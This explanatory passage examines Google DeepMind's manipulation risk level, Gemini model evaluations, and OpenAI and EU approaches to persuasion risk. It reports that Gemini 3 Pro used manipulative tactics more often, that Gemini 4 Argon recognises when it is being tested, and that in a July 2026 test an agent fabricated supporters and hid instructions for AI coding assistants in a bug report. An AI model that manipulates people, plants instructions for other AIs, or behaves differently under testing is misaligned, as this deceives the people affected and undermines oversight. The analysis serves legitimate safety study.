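### Why the security requirement is modest

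A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can remove its safeguards. Google DeepMind therefore recommends a level of security for each critical level. For manipulation, it recommends "Security level 2+", which includes background checks, round-the-clock incident response and other protections against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends the much stricter level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of an AI research team.

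The company says it chose the lower level because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Stricter security would also slow innovation.

The evidence on political persuasion fits the first reason fairly well. Changing the views of a large population takes many conversations, and most of the effect fades within months. But other manipulation can cause harm quickly. A fraud victim may send money the same afternoon, and an official can approve something in a moment that can't be undone. Slow harm can also go unnoticed for longer.

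The evidence on social defences is mixed. In one set of experiments, a general warning gave people some protection against a persuasive model, and an alert GitHub user helped stop the malicious code in July 2026. But the German university's email filter missed almost every phishing email. Strict security at Google would also do little good if criminals could get a similar ability from an open model. Google DeepMind similarly says that its recommendations will work only if the whole industry adopts them.

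### Gemini 3 Pro and its successor

Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the critical level for manipulation or come near the alert threshold. It based this conclusion mainly on an experiment with 610 people in the UK, which it ran before the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than cards did on most measures, but its results weren't statistically different from those of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

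The newer model used manipulative tactics more often than the older one. With simulated users, it did so even when the researchers told it only to help the user reach a decision. The company relies mainly on efficacy because the critical level concerns what a model can achieve when someone misuses it, so the increase didn't affect the conclusion.

Kowal and colleagues object that the experiment was too small to support such a comparison. On average, participants' odds of crossing the midpoint more than doubled from the older model to the newer one, but the margins of error were very wide. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is both more likely to attempt persuasion and more effective at it.

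An invented example shows how a large difference can fail to reach significance. Only people who start out opposed can cross the midpoint, so suppose there are 60 of them for each model:

| | Crossed the midpoint | Didn't | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 12 | 48 | 0.25 |
| Newer model | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |

The odds have doubled, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.6, so the data are compatible with both no change and a more than fourfold increase. The researchers would need about 170 initial opponents for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

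Kowal and colleagues are right that the experiment provides little evidence against an increase. But the release decision also depended on whether the results came near the alert threshold, and a model could be twice as effective as its predecessor and still be well below it. The report's section on manipulation gives no figure for that threshold, so outsiders can't check how close the results came to it. The later study of 10,101 people doesn't settle the dispute, because it compared Gemini 3 Pro only with cards, not with an earlier model.

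Small samples could also hide a gradual increase in manipulation over several generations of models. If each model were slightly more manipulative than the last, every comparison could be too weak to detect the change, even as the total increase became large. Comparing every model with the same cards protects against this, as long as the company also keeps the alert threshold fixed.

In October 2026, Google published a much longer, 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the report's summary, in which the company says it can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight. The summary doesn't list manipulation among them, which suggests the company was less worried about it, but the omission doesn't show how much more effective at manipulation the model had become.

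Zvi also reports that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being tested, which would make a low propensity score less reassuring than it was for Gemini 3 Pro.

xAI also tests for harmful manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it, alongside sections on weapons and cyberattacks.

### People who never talk to the model

The manipulation level applies to changes brought about through interactions with the model. Google DeepMind describes these as "direct human-AI interactions" in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). That description fits a chatbot well, but an agent can also influence people in other ways.

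Suppose an agent wants the former shopkeeper on the Market Street committee to vote for the closure. If it writes to her, either openly or posing as three worried parents, she is interacting with the model even if she doesn't know it, and the definition seems to cover both cases. But the agent could also persuade her neighbour to raise the subject over dinner, or publish claims about road accidents that her own AI assistant later repeats to her. She would then be talking only to the neighbour or to a different model, so a literal reading of the definition might exclude her change of mind.

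The same problem arises when the target is another AI. In the July 2026 test, the agent that invented people to support its request also hid instructions for any AI coding assistant that read its bug report. The manipulation level concerns people's beliefs and behaviour, so influence over an assistant would count, if at all, only through its effects on people.

It is also unclear which rules apply. Google DeepMind lists manipulation under misuse, meaning harm by people who use its models as weapons, but in July nobody had asked the agent to deceive a programmer. The company has a separate tracked level for models that act against their developers' intentions, based on stealth and awareness of their situation. That level applies when the company can't rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. An agent that deceived its own supervisors might come under it. One that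 deceives an outsider to finish a routine task doesn't fit either definition well, unless the deception is part of something else the rules cover, such as a cyberattack.

The rules do allow a broader reading. Under them, risk assessments will involve abilities such as agency and tool use, and tests should use suitable software around the model. The severe-harm condition could also account for how many people an agent reaches.

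The published tests cover less than the rules do. Akbulut and colleagues studied conversations between one person and one chatbot, and say their work doesn't assess models that write material for other influence campaigns. The researchers also recruited the participants, so the experiments wouldn't show whether a new model could get far more strangers to answer its messages.

King says Google DeepMind will next study how agentic abilities, sound and images affect manipulation. The week-long romance-fraud experiment is one possible model for such a test, although its volunteers had agreed to reply.

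### OpenAI and the European Union

In April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added its manipulation level, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its system for tracking severe risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company continued to track biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

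OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. iTnews reports that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion and manipulation before release and watch for manipulation afterwards.

Persuasion fits the last of the five criteria worst, at least when it works by shifting public opinion, because people can change their minds back and usually do to a large extent. But a stolen election would be very hard to remedy, even if the voters later regretted their choice. It is less clear that persuasion fails the other criteria. Researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of conversations, and a propagandist who can argue with a million people at once is arguably something new.

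An advantage of OpenAI's approach is that monitoring can show how people use a model outside a laboratory, perhaps including whether a propagandist gets replies. But monitoring starts only after release and covers only the company's own users. It could also miss changes in the model itself. For example, no individual conversation would have shown that OpenAI's update had made GPT-4o more persuasive.

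The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation, like cyberattacks, as a systemic risk that developers should manage in advance. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act it accompanies is binding and bans certain manipulative practices. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the ban applies to subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

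A law probably needs a condition of this kind, since it might otherwise ban a lot of ordinary advertising. But the condition makes compliance hard to test, because researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure small losses, such as part of a bonus, and treat them as a sign of what could happen when more is at stake. They also say that small harms to many people may add up to a large harm to society, which a test of harm to each person separately could miss.
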